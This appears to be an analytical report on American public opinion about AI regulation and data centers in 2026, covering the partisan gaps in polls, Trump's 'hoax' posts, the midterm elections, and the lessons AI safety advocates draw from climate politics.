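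The share who thought the government had done too little rose in both parties, but the rise could be due to chance. Across the whole sample, it was 2.5 points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 7.2. The gap between the parties was 24 points in spring and 22 in summer, which is far too large to be due to chance.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a release on the spring survey, nonetheless described opinion on AI regulation as "less polarized". It based this on another question, about whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, a gap of 65 points. This was the smallest gap of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. People in both parties were also more likely to say that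 Harris and Trump would have done about the same on AI (22%) than on immigration (6% or 7%).

AI divides the parties less than immigration does, but a 65-point gap is poor evidence of agreement. The question behind that gap mostly measures what people think of Trump and Harris. The question about too little regulation comes closer to measuring opinion about AI.

Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the center, made a better argument when he said that demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue" because majorities in both parties share it. Both parties can have majorities in favor even when they are 22 points apart. Most of the party's supporters agree with a Republican politician who backs stricter AI rules, while less than a third agree with one who backs more climate action, judging by Pew's March 2026 poll. In summer, only 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much to regulate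 AI, while 31% said it had done about the right amount.

### Data centers

Opposition to data centers, the large computing facilities that AI runs on, grew much faster than support for regulation. It rose 12 points in four months across the whole Annenberg sample, and by about as much among the people interviewed twice. Many of those people must have changed their minds about data centers, but they didn't become more pessimistic about AI over the same months. Something about data centers themselves, such as electricity bills, water use or news of a project nearby, was turning people against them.

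By September, Republicans opposed a data center in their own community by 52% to 18%, according to UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026). Even the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed one, by 42% to 25%.

Republicans appear much more supportive of data centers in the New York Times/Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters, conducted between 8 and 13 September. Asked about building them in the United States generally, 49% of Republicans were in favor and 47% were against (TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026)). Among Democrats, 18% were in favor and 75% were against.

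Republican support for data centers was 18% in the UMass poll and 49% in the Times poll, while opposition was about the same in both. Support differed partly because many people accept something for the country that they wouldn't want near their homes. The UMass question also let respondents neither support nor oppose a data center, and about a quarter of them chose that option, while nearly every Republican in the Times poll took a side.

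Democrats and Republicans also oppose data centers for different reasons. Democratic opponents were almost twice as likely as Republican opponents to mention the environment, while Republican opponents were more likely to say that they distrust AI in general, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026), a Spanish version of the Times's report. A developer who promised to use only clean power might win over some Democratic opponents but few Republican ones. People who warn of AI catastrophe shouldn't assume that either group shares their concern, since only 18% of opponents gave a general distrust of AI as their reason and the poll had no question about AI safety.

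### Which party voters trust

In the same poll, voters said which party they trusted more to handle AI. Republicans led by 42% to 40%, a difference within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, notes that AI was the only issue on which Republicans led. Democrats led by seven points on both the economy and immigration.

The remaining 18% chose neither party. On health care, Democrats led 60% to 36% (Fox 5 NY's *Democrats gaining advantage ahead of midterms as Trump's ratings sink* (2026)), leaving only 4% who chose neither. Many voters apparently hadn't decided which party they preferred on AI, and they had little reason to, since fewer than 1% called AI or data centers the most important issue for their vote.

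The parties were nearly tied overall, but voters were divided by age. Republicans trailed by 32 points among voters under 30 and led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64. Despite the party's small overall lead, 57% of respondents in the UMass poll, which surveyed adults in general, said Trump had handled AI poorly, and 23% said he had handled it well.

### Why the gap depends on the question

The gap between the parties in these polls ranges from 1 to 65 points, depending on the question. The table adds two proposals from a February survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation and a Pew question from June.

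| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Favor an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 82% | 78% | 4 |
| Favor a new federal agency to oversee AI | 85% | 79% | 6 |
| Doubt the government can regulate AI effectively | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 |
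| Say it is very or extremely important for the U.S. to lead in AI | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | 73% | 8% | 65 |

The partisan gap tends to be wider when a question brings the current government to mind. Asking whether AI worries people mentions no politician, whereas asking what the government "has done" invites Republicans to defend a Republican administration, and comparing Trump with Harris does so openly. Researchers could test this by asking half of a sample whether "the government" has done too little and the other half whether "the Trump administration" has. If loyalty to the president matters, the partisan gap should be wider in the second group.

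The parties were six points apart on the federal agency but 22 points apart on whether government has done too little, which fits this explanation. A new agency would mean more regulation, yet 79% of Republicans favored it. But the surveys' methods also differ. In the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents came from online panels that people volunteer to join, and they learned about each proposal before giving an opinion. Support would probably be lower among people who first hear of the agency from an opponent.

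Loyalty to the president can't explain every difference between the parties. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm environmental protection, a 21-point gap that seems to reflect the parties' older disagreement about the environment. The gap was 16 points on jobs, but only nine on children's safety online and nine on privacy. A campaign against AI's energy use would therefore start with a wider partisan split than one about children's safety.

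### What party leaders were saying

Trump declared that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and was in a race for global dominance, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). His administration reversed earlier federal oversight and promoted deregulation and new infrastructure. Biden had also wanted to keep advanced AI away from adversaries, so rivalry with China was not purely a Republican theme.

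Republicans care more than Democrats about winning the AI race, but in the same survey, fewer of them thought China was ahead (30%, compared with 43% of Democrats). If fear of China drove the wish to lead, Democrats should have been more eager to win. Republicans may have adopted the goal from Trump, or they may care more about national power.

The White House's allies met resistance from other Republicans over limiting state AI laws. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators, including nearly every Republican, voted down a moratorium that would have limited states' ability to regulate AI. Tech Brew describes a growing split between the party's populists and its Silicon Valley supporters. An executive order later that year, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, kept the idea of a single national policy.

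Voters hadn't divided by party over whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans preferred the federal government, and 15% of each party preferred the states. A third of all respondents weren't sure. Support for federal leadership doesn't necessarily mean support for striking down existing state laws.

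By the second week of September, some Republicans were openly asking for AI rules. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, wrote that the government needed guardrails and promised to make AI regulation one of his priorities. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted a complete pause in AI development. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, planned to appear at a conference on AI regulation with Senator Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent who had called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez supported Sanders's proposals, but many Democrats in Congress had not adopted them.

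Voters split on climate after years of fairly consistent signals from their leaders. On AI, both parties' signals were mixed in early September 2026. Trump praised speed while Bannon attacked the companies, and some Democratic leaders demanded a pause while the rest offered no clear plan. These mixed signals may be why Republicans and Democrats remained close in how much they worried about AI, but they don't explain the 22-point gap on regulation, which already existed.

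### Opinion outside the United States

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. Average support ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China, and was 5.4 in the United States. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a risk, but did not differ significantly between people on the left and the right.

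Participants also chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals that varied in purpose, in who would write the rules, and in whether the rules would be national or international. Proposals meant to protect safety were about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those meant to promote innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would prefer rules written by governments to rules written by technology firms more strongly than people on the right would, but they found no such difference.

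These results combine all seven countries, which could hide a divide in one of them. If Americans on the right scored 0.7 points lower than Americans on the left, and ideology made no difference elsewhere, the combined difference would be only about 0.1 points, because the United States supplied about a seventh of the sample. Such a divide is plausible, since the United States stood out in this way in the 25-country survey of climate skepticism.

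In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The statistical model assumed that politics shapes opinions about AI and not the reverse, so it can't show which came first.

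The two studies also measured politics differently. Cremaschi and colleagues used the party people intended to vote for, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. People's views on public ownership may be a poor predictor of their views on AI, even where their party's position is a good one.

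## Trump's "hoax" posts of September 2026 and the party gap on AI

In early September 2026, Republican voters could hear their party's leaders praise AI and demand rules for it in the same week. Then, over a few days, President Trump gave them a much simpler cue by telling them that the danger from AI was a hoax and that the people warning about it were the same ones who had warned about climate change.

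### From Saturday to Tuesday

Amodei published his call to slow down on Saturday 12 September. Altman backed him over the weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). On Sunday Trump called demands for regulation "treasonous," according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

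On Monday, Trump posted repeatedly about AI. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, likening it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." In one post quoted by Hindustan Times, he called fears of an AI takeover even wilder than "the Global Warming Scam." In another, he wrote that people who say AI will destroy the world, and that data centers are bad for a neighborhood, "are the same people" who had predicted that climate change would end the world, and that they had moved on to the next hoax after that one failed.

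The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles. On speakerphone, Trump told an audience of investors and executives that "the robots will not be taking over." Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

Comparing AI to climate change is an efficient cue because most Republicans already have an opinion about climate change. In Gallup's 2026 poll, only 28% of Republicans said the effects of warming had begun. A Republican who has never heard of an AI agent can apply their opinion about climate change to AI without learning about the technology.

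But Trump's post also grouped opponents of data centers with people who fear extinction from AI. About half of Republicans opposed data centers, so he was accusing many of his own voters of being on the other side.

### Growth, China and the companies' motives

One of Trump's three main reasons for rejecting a slowdown was money. He called AI and data centers the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History," bigger than oil or the internet, and told readers not to kill the golden goose. Stocks slipped that Monday morning because investors thought slower construction would reduce demand for chips and building materials.

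Trump also said China was the only one happy about the campaign against AI. Altman answered that companies need the government's help to coordinate internationally. The two men could agree that falling behind China would be bad and still disagree about whether China would keep to a deal.

Trump also distrusted the companies. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." According to Basu, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, and his podcast co-hosts suggested instead that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to the threat from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. That would make sense if regulation protected the big companies from free competitors. Trump and Sacks were making nearly opposite accusations, because regulation can't easily both bankrupt those companies and protect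 them.

Like Karpf, some people who distrust the companies still take the danger seriously. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future called the companies' leaders "self-interested billionaires" and wanted strict regulation.

Growth and competition with China are reasons to accept a risk, but they don't show that it is imaginary. Trump could have told Republicans that the risk was real but worth taking. By calling it a hoax, he gave them no reason to weigh it against the benefits.

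### What Republicans could take "hoax" to mean

On Tuesday the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, gave reporters a milder version of Trump's claim. He described a familiar pattern in which the media and social media get "spun up" over a catastrophe and everyone says we'll be dead in ten years. He said Trump's point was that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years."

Few of the experts who have signed warnings would disagree with that as a forecast, since most don't claim that extinction is certain or give a date. A Republican who accepts Johnson's version can still think there is a 5% chance of disaster and want safety tests, but Trump's version is much harder to reconcile with those views.

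Other Republicans and allies disagreed openly. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders headlined a Washington forum called the Pro-Human Assembly that Tuesday (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said that data center companies had dug their own grave. Stan (2026) calls this an unusually direct break with a president of his own party in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*.

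Trump's message also became less clear. On 19 September he blamed the "hoax" on the "Radical Left" but in the same post promised an "AI Force" and an AI czar. Ten days later he signed a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI, and told reporters that the companies would "self-police" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Republicans who followed the news closely had now heard that AI's dangers were invented and that AI companies needed policing. They could reconcile the two claims by deciding that AI needs some checks but no new laws.

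### What the polls found

Politico's pollster surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, so some people answered before Monday's posts and others after. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by 2024 vote. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. More Democratic voters saw a significant risk (26% against 17%), and nearly equal shares of the two sides saw a moderate risk. The table adds these three answers together.

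| Dates in 2026 | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity (by 2024 vote) | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| 13–15 September | AI development should pause (by 2024 vote) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 7–15 October | The government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves (Georgia) | 82% | 61% | 21 |

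The 24-point gap in the third row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Someone can be worried about AI without choosing "very serious," which is a stronger answer than "moderate risk," so the gap doesn't mean that the parties moved apart within a week.

Politico's poll also found that many Americans, particularly Trump voters, want to keep the lead over other countries, as quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). But the two sides were already 11 points apart on whether AI might destroy humanity, and only three points further apart on a pause. Fear of losing to China may explain why many people who see a risk don't want to pause, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the gap between the parties.

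An AP-NORC poll taken from 24 to 28 September found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans chose "too fast," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The parties mostly agreed that it was important for the government to keep AI under human control. About eight in ten adults, including most Republicans, called this extremely or very important. Slightly fewer than half of adults said the same about competing with China.

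As in earlier polls, the party gap was wider on questions where one answer meant disagreeing with the president. Trump's claim that a strong president is a sufficient guardrail assumes human control of AI, whereas saying that AI is moving too fast comes close to agreeing with Amodei.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

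In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 9% opposed them. Opposition this low limits how large a partisan split could be. If Republicans are 30% of adults, only 30% of them would be opposed even if every opponent was a Republican.

The Georgia poll in the last row of the table surveyed 1,000 likely voters by telephone. Its question happened to offer a choice between government regulation and companies policing themselves, the approach Trump had just signed up to, and 61% of Republicans chose government regulation. Some had probably never heard of the accord, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republican voters simply take their opinions on AI from the president.

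### Did the posts widen the gap?

The party gap on AI predates Trump's "hoax" posts of September 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the parties were already 22 points apart in early summer on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The 21-point gap in Georgia in October is almost the same, though it comes from a different question in a single state.

To measure a change, pollsters need to ask the same question before and after. In Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, 64% of likely voters said in mid-September that the government needs to regulate AI, up from 61% in March. Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives also got nearly the same result as in March.

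Support could have fallen among Republicans without lowering these national figures, but only if it rose among other voters. Suppose a third of Rasmussen's voters were Republicans and their support for regulation fell by ten points. For total support to rise by three points, everyone else's would have had to rise by nine or ten. That is possible, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened between the two polls, but it would be a large shift.

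YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers a longer period. Between 2023 and the latest reading, the share concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The whole gap comes from liberals becoming more worried. A campaign by Trump to calm conservatives' fears can't explain the gap unless their worry had first risen and then fallen back to where it started.

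Answers to questions about speed are the best evidence that Republicans' views changed. YouGov asked about it three times before the posts, and AP-NORC asked afterwards. The wording varied a little. Some of the YouGov polls also let people avoid choosing an answer, so the last two columns give the share among those who chose one.

| Dates in 2026 | Democrats who say too fast | Republicans who say too fast | Democrats, of those who chose | Republicans, of those who chose |
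| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9–11 May | 77% | 68% | 77% | 68% |
| 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% | 77% | 69% |
| 25–27 July | 68% | 56% | 76% | 63% |
| 24–28 September | about 75% | about 50% | about 75% | about 50% |

The May and June figures come from YouGov (2026), and the July figures also come from YouGov. The June adjustment assumes that hardly anyone in either party found AI too slow, and the July adjustment assumes that the same share of each party gave no answer.

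On comparable figures, worry about AI hardly changed among Democrats, while among Republicans it fell in July and seems to have fallen further by late September. We would expect this pattern if Republicans were following Trump, but we might also see it if AP-NORC's Republicans were less worried than YouGov's to begin with, because the two organizations recruit people differently. The July drop came before Trump's "hoax" posts, so they can't have caused it, although he had been praising speed all year.

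Also in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning about extinction, Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and candidates fought over data centers. Republicans may have reacted against Sanders as much as they followed Trump. Researchers had the same difficulty separating these two influences on Republican opinion about climate change.

Comparing people who answered Politico's poll on the first day with those who answered on the last could be a sharper test. But if a third of the sample voted for Trump and equal numbers answered each day, there would be only about 230 Trump voters a day. The margin of error on the difference between the two days would then be about nine points, so the comparison would detect only a very large effect.

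A panel of Republicans interviewed in both August and October could show whether those who had heard about the posts changed their minds more than those who had not. An experiment could show Republicans the "hoax" posts, news of the accord, both or neither, then ask whether AI is moving too fast. Detecting a five-point drop in the share who say it is, 80% of the time, would take roughly 1,600 Republicans in each group. The group that saw both would be the most interesting because it would show whether news of the accord cancels out the effect of the posts.

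The most I'd conclude from the polls above is that the posts may have made Republicans less likely to say that AI is moving too fast, perhaps by several points, but did not persuade most of them that AI is safe or that the government should stay out of it.

### Which party voters trust on AI

Polls differ on which party gains from AI as an issue. Republicans led by two points in the New York Times/Siena poll that ended on 13 September. About a week later, Rasmussen Reports found Democrats with a significant advantage. The parties were close in the AP-NORC poll, in which about four in ten adults trusted neither on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally.

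Much of this disagreement probably comes from the answer choices. When pollsters ask people to pick a party, those without a real preference may lean slightly one way, which can look like a lead for that party. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy when given that option. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half told AP-NORC that their own party was better on AI.

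Opinion of Trump was clearer, with 67% of adults disapproving of how he handled AI. A president that unpopular on an issue can still influence his own party's voters, but he may also push everyone else toward the opposite view.

### Money on both sides

Voters also heard about AI from super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. HR NEWS (2026) describes the two main networks, drawing on The Intercept's analysis of campaign finance records.

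Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants one national set of AI rules, which in practice would mean blocking state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and opposes overriding state laws. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

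Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, and two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First. In the climate fight, fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks mostly worked through one party. On AI, rival parts of the same industry are paying for both positions in both parties, which should make it harder for voters to connect either position with a party.

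The biggest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety law. Its network spent about $8.2 million against him, while Public First's network spent about $13.2 million for him. Bores lost in June by about four points to Micah Lasher, who had the governor's support and $10 million from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg.

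Leading the Future could call that a win, but many observers thought its attacks had helped Bores by letting him run against the AI industry. Because every side spent so much money, the result can't show what effect the attacks had.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but far less on the general election. By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, though it still had $34 million on hand, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to competitive general election races. The Intercept attributes the drop to public hostility to data centers and AI. If that is right, the industry's spending had little chance to shape how most voters saw AI in November.

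### Data centers in the midterms

Democrats won a large victory in the midterm elections on 3 November, and data centers were part of the campaign. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. In the same poll, 76% opposed a new one in their own community (Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

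These figures make the issue look more important to voters than it was. Voters could call any number of issues a major factor, and roughly nine in ten said government corruption was one, according to CBS News (2026). When they had to choose a single issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Before the election, fewer than 1% of likely voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue.

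CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, and concludes that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates. But most Republicans were also opposed, and they mostly voted Republican anyway. If Democrats won 54% of the vote, and 90% of their voters and 60% of Republican voters opposed data centers, then 76% of all voters would be opposed, as in the NBC poll. Democrats would have won 64% of those opponents even if nobody had chosen a candidate because of data centers.

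Individual races give only slightly better evidence. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted over tax breaks for data centers and beat him. The Republican Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that data centers were an "anchor" around Husted's neck. But Trump's approval was 38% in early exit polls, and voters were unhappy about prices, so Husted might well have lost without the issue.

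Voters who think AI does more harm than good were more likely to oppose data centers, but none of this was a vote on the risk of extinction from AI.

The campaign may affect what each party says about AI. Democrats have reason to keep attacking data centers, and if they do, Republicans will hear more criticism of AI from politicians they dislike. The lesson for Republican politicians is less obvious. In Texas, Abbott had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development" before he announced a halt to new data center permits, and Attorney General Ken Paxton also changed his position. Both lost, Abbott to a Democrat who told voters the halt was "in name only."

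## The climate lessons that AI safety advocates propose

People who warn about AI have been drawing lessons from the partisan split over climate change in the United States since at least 2023. They mostly want AI safety to avoid a similar split, but they disagree about what caused the one over climate. They therefore give conflicting advice about whether to speak gently or bluntly, which harms to talk about, and how far to stay out of party politics.

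### Gentle and blunt warnings

Some advocates see the political split over climate change as a warning against forceful argument. They point out that many Americans grew more skeptical that humans were warming the planet while scientists grew more certain of it. Experts who sound too sure of an AI catastrophe, or who treat doubters as idiots, could provoke the same reaction. These advocates recommend admitting uncertainty, showing respect and letting people think the question through for themselves.

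Arguing politely and humbly is good advice for a conversation, but as a lesson from climate it probably rests on a misreading of what happened. Republicans' opinions seem to have depended more on which politicians took each side than on how politely anyone argued, so a humbler tone from Al Gore, a prominent Democrat, would probably have made little difference.

The 2023 Second Thoughts essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* also recommends patience. It argues that climate policy advanced because people spent decades building organizations and getting to know politicians while clean technology became cheaper. It says AI safety needs the same groundwork, along with hopeful messages and small early victories, such as requiring watermarks on AI-generated content. As an example of what to avoid, it cites a *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone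 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that governments should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to stop large AI training runs. Second Thoughts accepts the logic, since a risk of war is better than certain extinction, but calls the article "lousy communication" because it rushed ordinary readers through an argument that specialists had discussed for years.

The case for hopeful messages is weaker than the case for groundwork, because the 63-country tournament produced little evidence that gloomy facts make people stop paying attention.

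The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, chose to be blunt in its 2024 communications strategy. Advocates often talk of shifting the Overton window, the range of ideas that people consider acceptable, but MIRI wants to "shatter" it. It argues that many other groups already offer a watered-down message that their own staff don't believe, and that audiences can tell when someone is trying to manage their reactions. Above all, it argues that politicians won't pass drastic laws unless they understand that the alternative could be everyone's death.

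In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares illustrates the argument about drastic laws with SB 1047, a California bill that by his account mainly required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. One of its writers concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid, because politicians who hear that AI could kill everyone and then see a bill about paperwork will suspect that something is wrong. He admits that the veto fits both views.

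He finds better evidence in the response to his book. Of about seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky asked for an endorsement, five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials declined to comment, and at the time no member of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public. In December 2025, MIRI (2025) wrote that the book had influenced the thinking of members of Congress but that it was not yet clear how much would result.

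Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports more success in Britain. Although people had advised the campaign group ControlAI to stick to current issues, it briefed more than 150 lawmakers about extinction risk in just over a year, and 112 of them backed its campaign for binding regulation. This counts against the claim that politicians won't listen to talk of extinction. It doesn't show that a milder pitch would have done worse, since nobody tried one on a comparable group. Lawmakers who accept a briefing may already be interested, and backing a campaign is a smaller commitment than voting for a law.

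Gentle and blunt communicators disagree less than they seem to. Soares says he uses "courage" to describe what people say, not their tone, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash. A speaker can state the risk of extinction plainly while being polite and honest about uncertainty.

### Everyday harms, deadlines and crises

MIRI's approach is harder to reconcile with the advice to start from everyday harms. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner who began reading about AI in the summer of 2026, offers five lessons. One is that climate advocates relied too long on facts and fear. The campaigner writes that people began to care when they heard about things that affected their own lives. AI advocates talk about bioweapons and coups, yet in a survey by Anthropic, job loss was the most common concern, at 64%, and rogue AI the least common, at 27%.

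In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who fear extinction but talk instead about jobs or data centers' water use are being dishonest, and that listeners notice. This objection is weaker against people who sincerely worry about both. MIRI itself has broadened its coverage with a daily news service, introduced in *Announcing* (2026), that also reports on jobs and privacy, partly to reach readers who have never heard of existential risk.

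The campaigner's other lessons need more adjustment before they fit AI:

- **Don't invent a cliff.** Many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as the point of no return, although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, advocates had to explain that they hadn't lost. A predicted date for human-level AI could cause the same trouble. But AI may have a real cliff, the point at which a system escapes human control, and nobody knows where it is.
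- **Don't treat adaptation as surrender.** Climate advocates long neglected flood defenses and similar measures because they seemed defeatist. Societies can prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks or job losses too, but they can't adapt to extinction.
- **Don't write off China.** Advocates once saw it as a wrecker of climate agreements, and it now installs more renewable capacity than the rest of the world combined. But China profits from selling solar panels, and a limit on AI would offer no similar reward.
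- **Don't wait for a crisis.** Hurricanes and floods have brought little change in proportion to the problem. The campaigner cites the writer Roman Krznaric, who argues that a crisis leads to rapid change only when a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas are also present.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Activists had been demanding a test ban for years and diplomats had already been negotiating one, so this is less of an exception to the last lesson than it looks. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the campaigner thought AI safety had plenty of policy ideas but lacked a broad movement. MIRI's 2024 strategy ruled out investing in protests, but MIRI has since asked supporters to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people sign up.

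Another proposal is an AI version of Climate Outreach, the British charity behind Britain Talks Climate. A neutral organization would test messages on groups with different values, share the results for free, and train doctors, scientists and religious leaders to talk to people who would never look up AI safety themselves. Supporters of the proposal say existing groups do parts of this work, but none does all of it.

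Critics of the plan doubt that a lack of public engagement is AI safety's main problem, and suggest that civil servants or professional bodies might be a more useful audience. Climate researchers have some evidence that one part of the plan, using trusted messengers, helps, but they have rarely shown that the other part, dividing the public into groups, makes messages work better.

### Friends in both parties

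Jeffrey Heninger, who studied how American environmentalism became partisan, gives the most detailed case for neutrality in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*. He argues that environmentalists allied with Al Gore and other Democrats without also courting rising Republicans, some of whom would have been interested. They then gave opponents easy targets by backing a badly designed energy tax in 1993 and the Kyoto treaty. His main advice is to find allies in both parties and to keep trying after a split begins. He also advises activists to stay out of unrelated causes, because more people agree with them about the environment than about all three of the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

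*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes a similar argument with an imaginary astronomer who announces that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth and then keeps posting about zoning reform. People would begin to wonder whether the asteroid was real. The essay also warns that a message meant for everyone doesn't prevent polarization by itself. Climate campaigners appealed to concern for polar bears and the future of everyone's children, but opinion still split along party lines.

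*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, the main reply to Heninger, finds little evidence that environmentalists could have won over Republicans in the early 1990s. Perhaps the split was inevitable once climate policies began to threaten the profits of fossil fuel companies, which were powerful enough to find political allies. The review adds that without Gore, perhaps neither party would have supported serious action. Congressional votes on the environment had divided by party since at least the 1970s, which strengthens this reply. But British Conservatives supported strong climate laws for more than a decade, so politicians' choices can at least delay a split.

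Advocates who want to influence policy also have to work with whoever is in office. Those who helped the Biden administration with its 2023 executive order on AI weren't necessarily campaigning for Democrats, yet Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

AI safety has unusually varied supporters, though they may agree only on what they want to stop. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing.

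In *The Flood*, Leicht gives the example of a 2026 draft bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have applied a version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI nationwide, in exchange for overriding many other state laws. Prominent safety groups had joined unions, child safety groups and populists in defending state laws, so they rejected the bill, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht fears that politicians who might accept such trades will now keep quiet. He concedes that the bill probably wouldn't have passed anyway and that the groups weren't unreasonable to hold out for a better deal.

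### Does an issue need a party to own it?

*Preventing AI Safety Politicization* argues that if one party came to oppose all AI safety measures, there would be little long-term hope of averting the worst dangers. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* questions whether strict regulation could pass without a political movement behind it. In the United States, a movement determined to pass a law may have to accept help from whichever party offers it.

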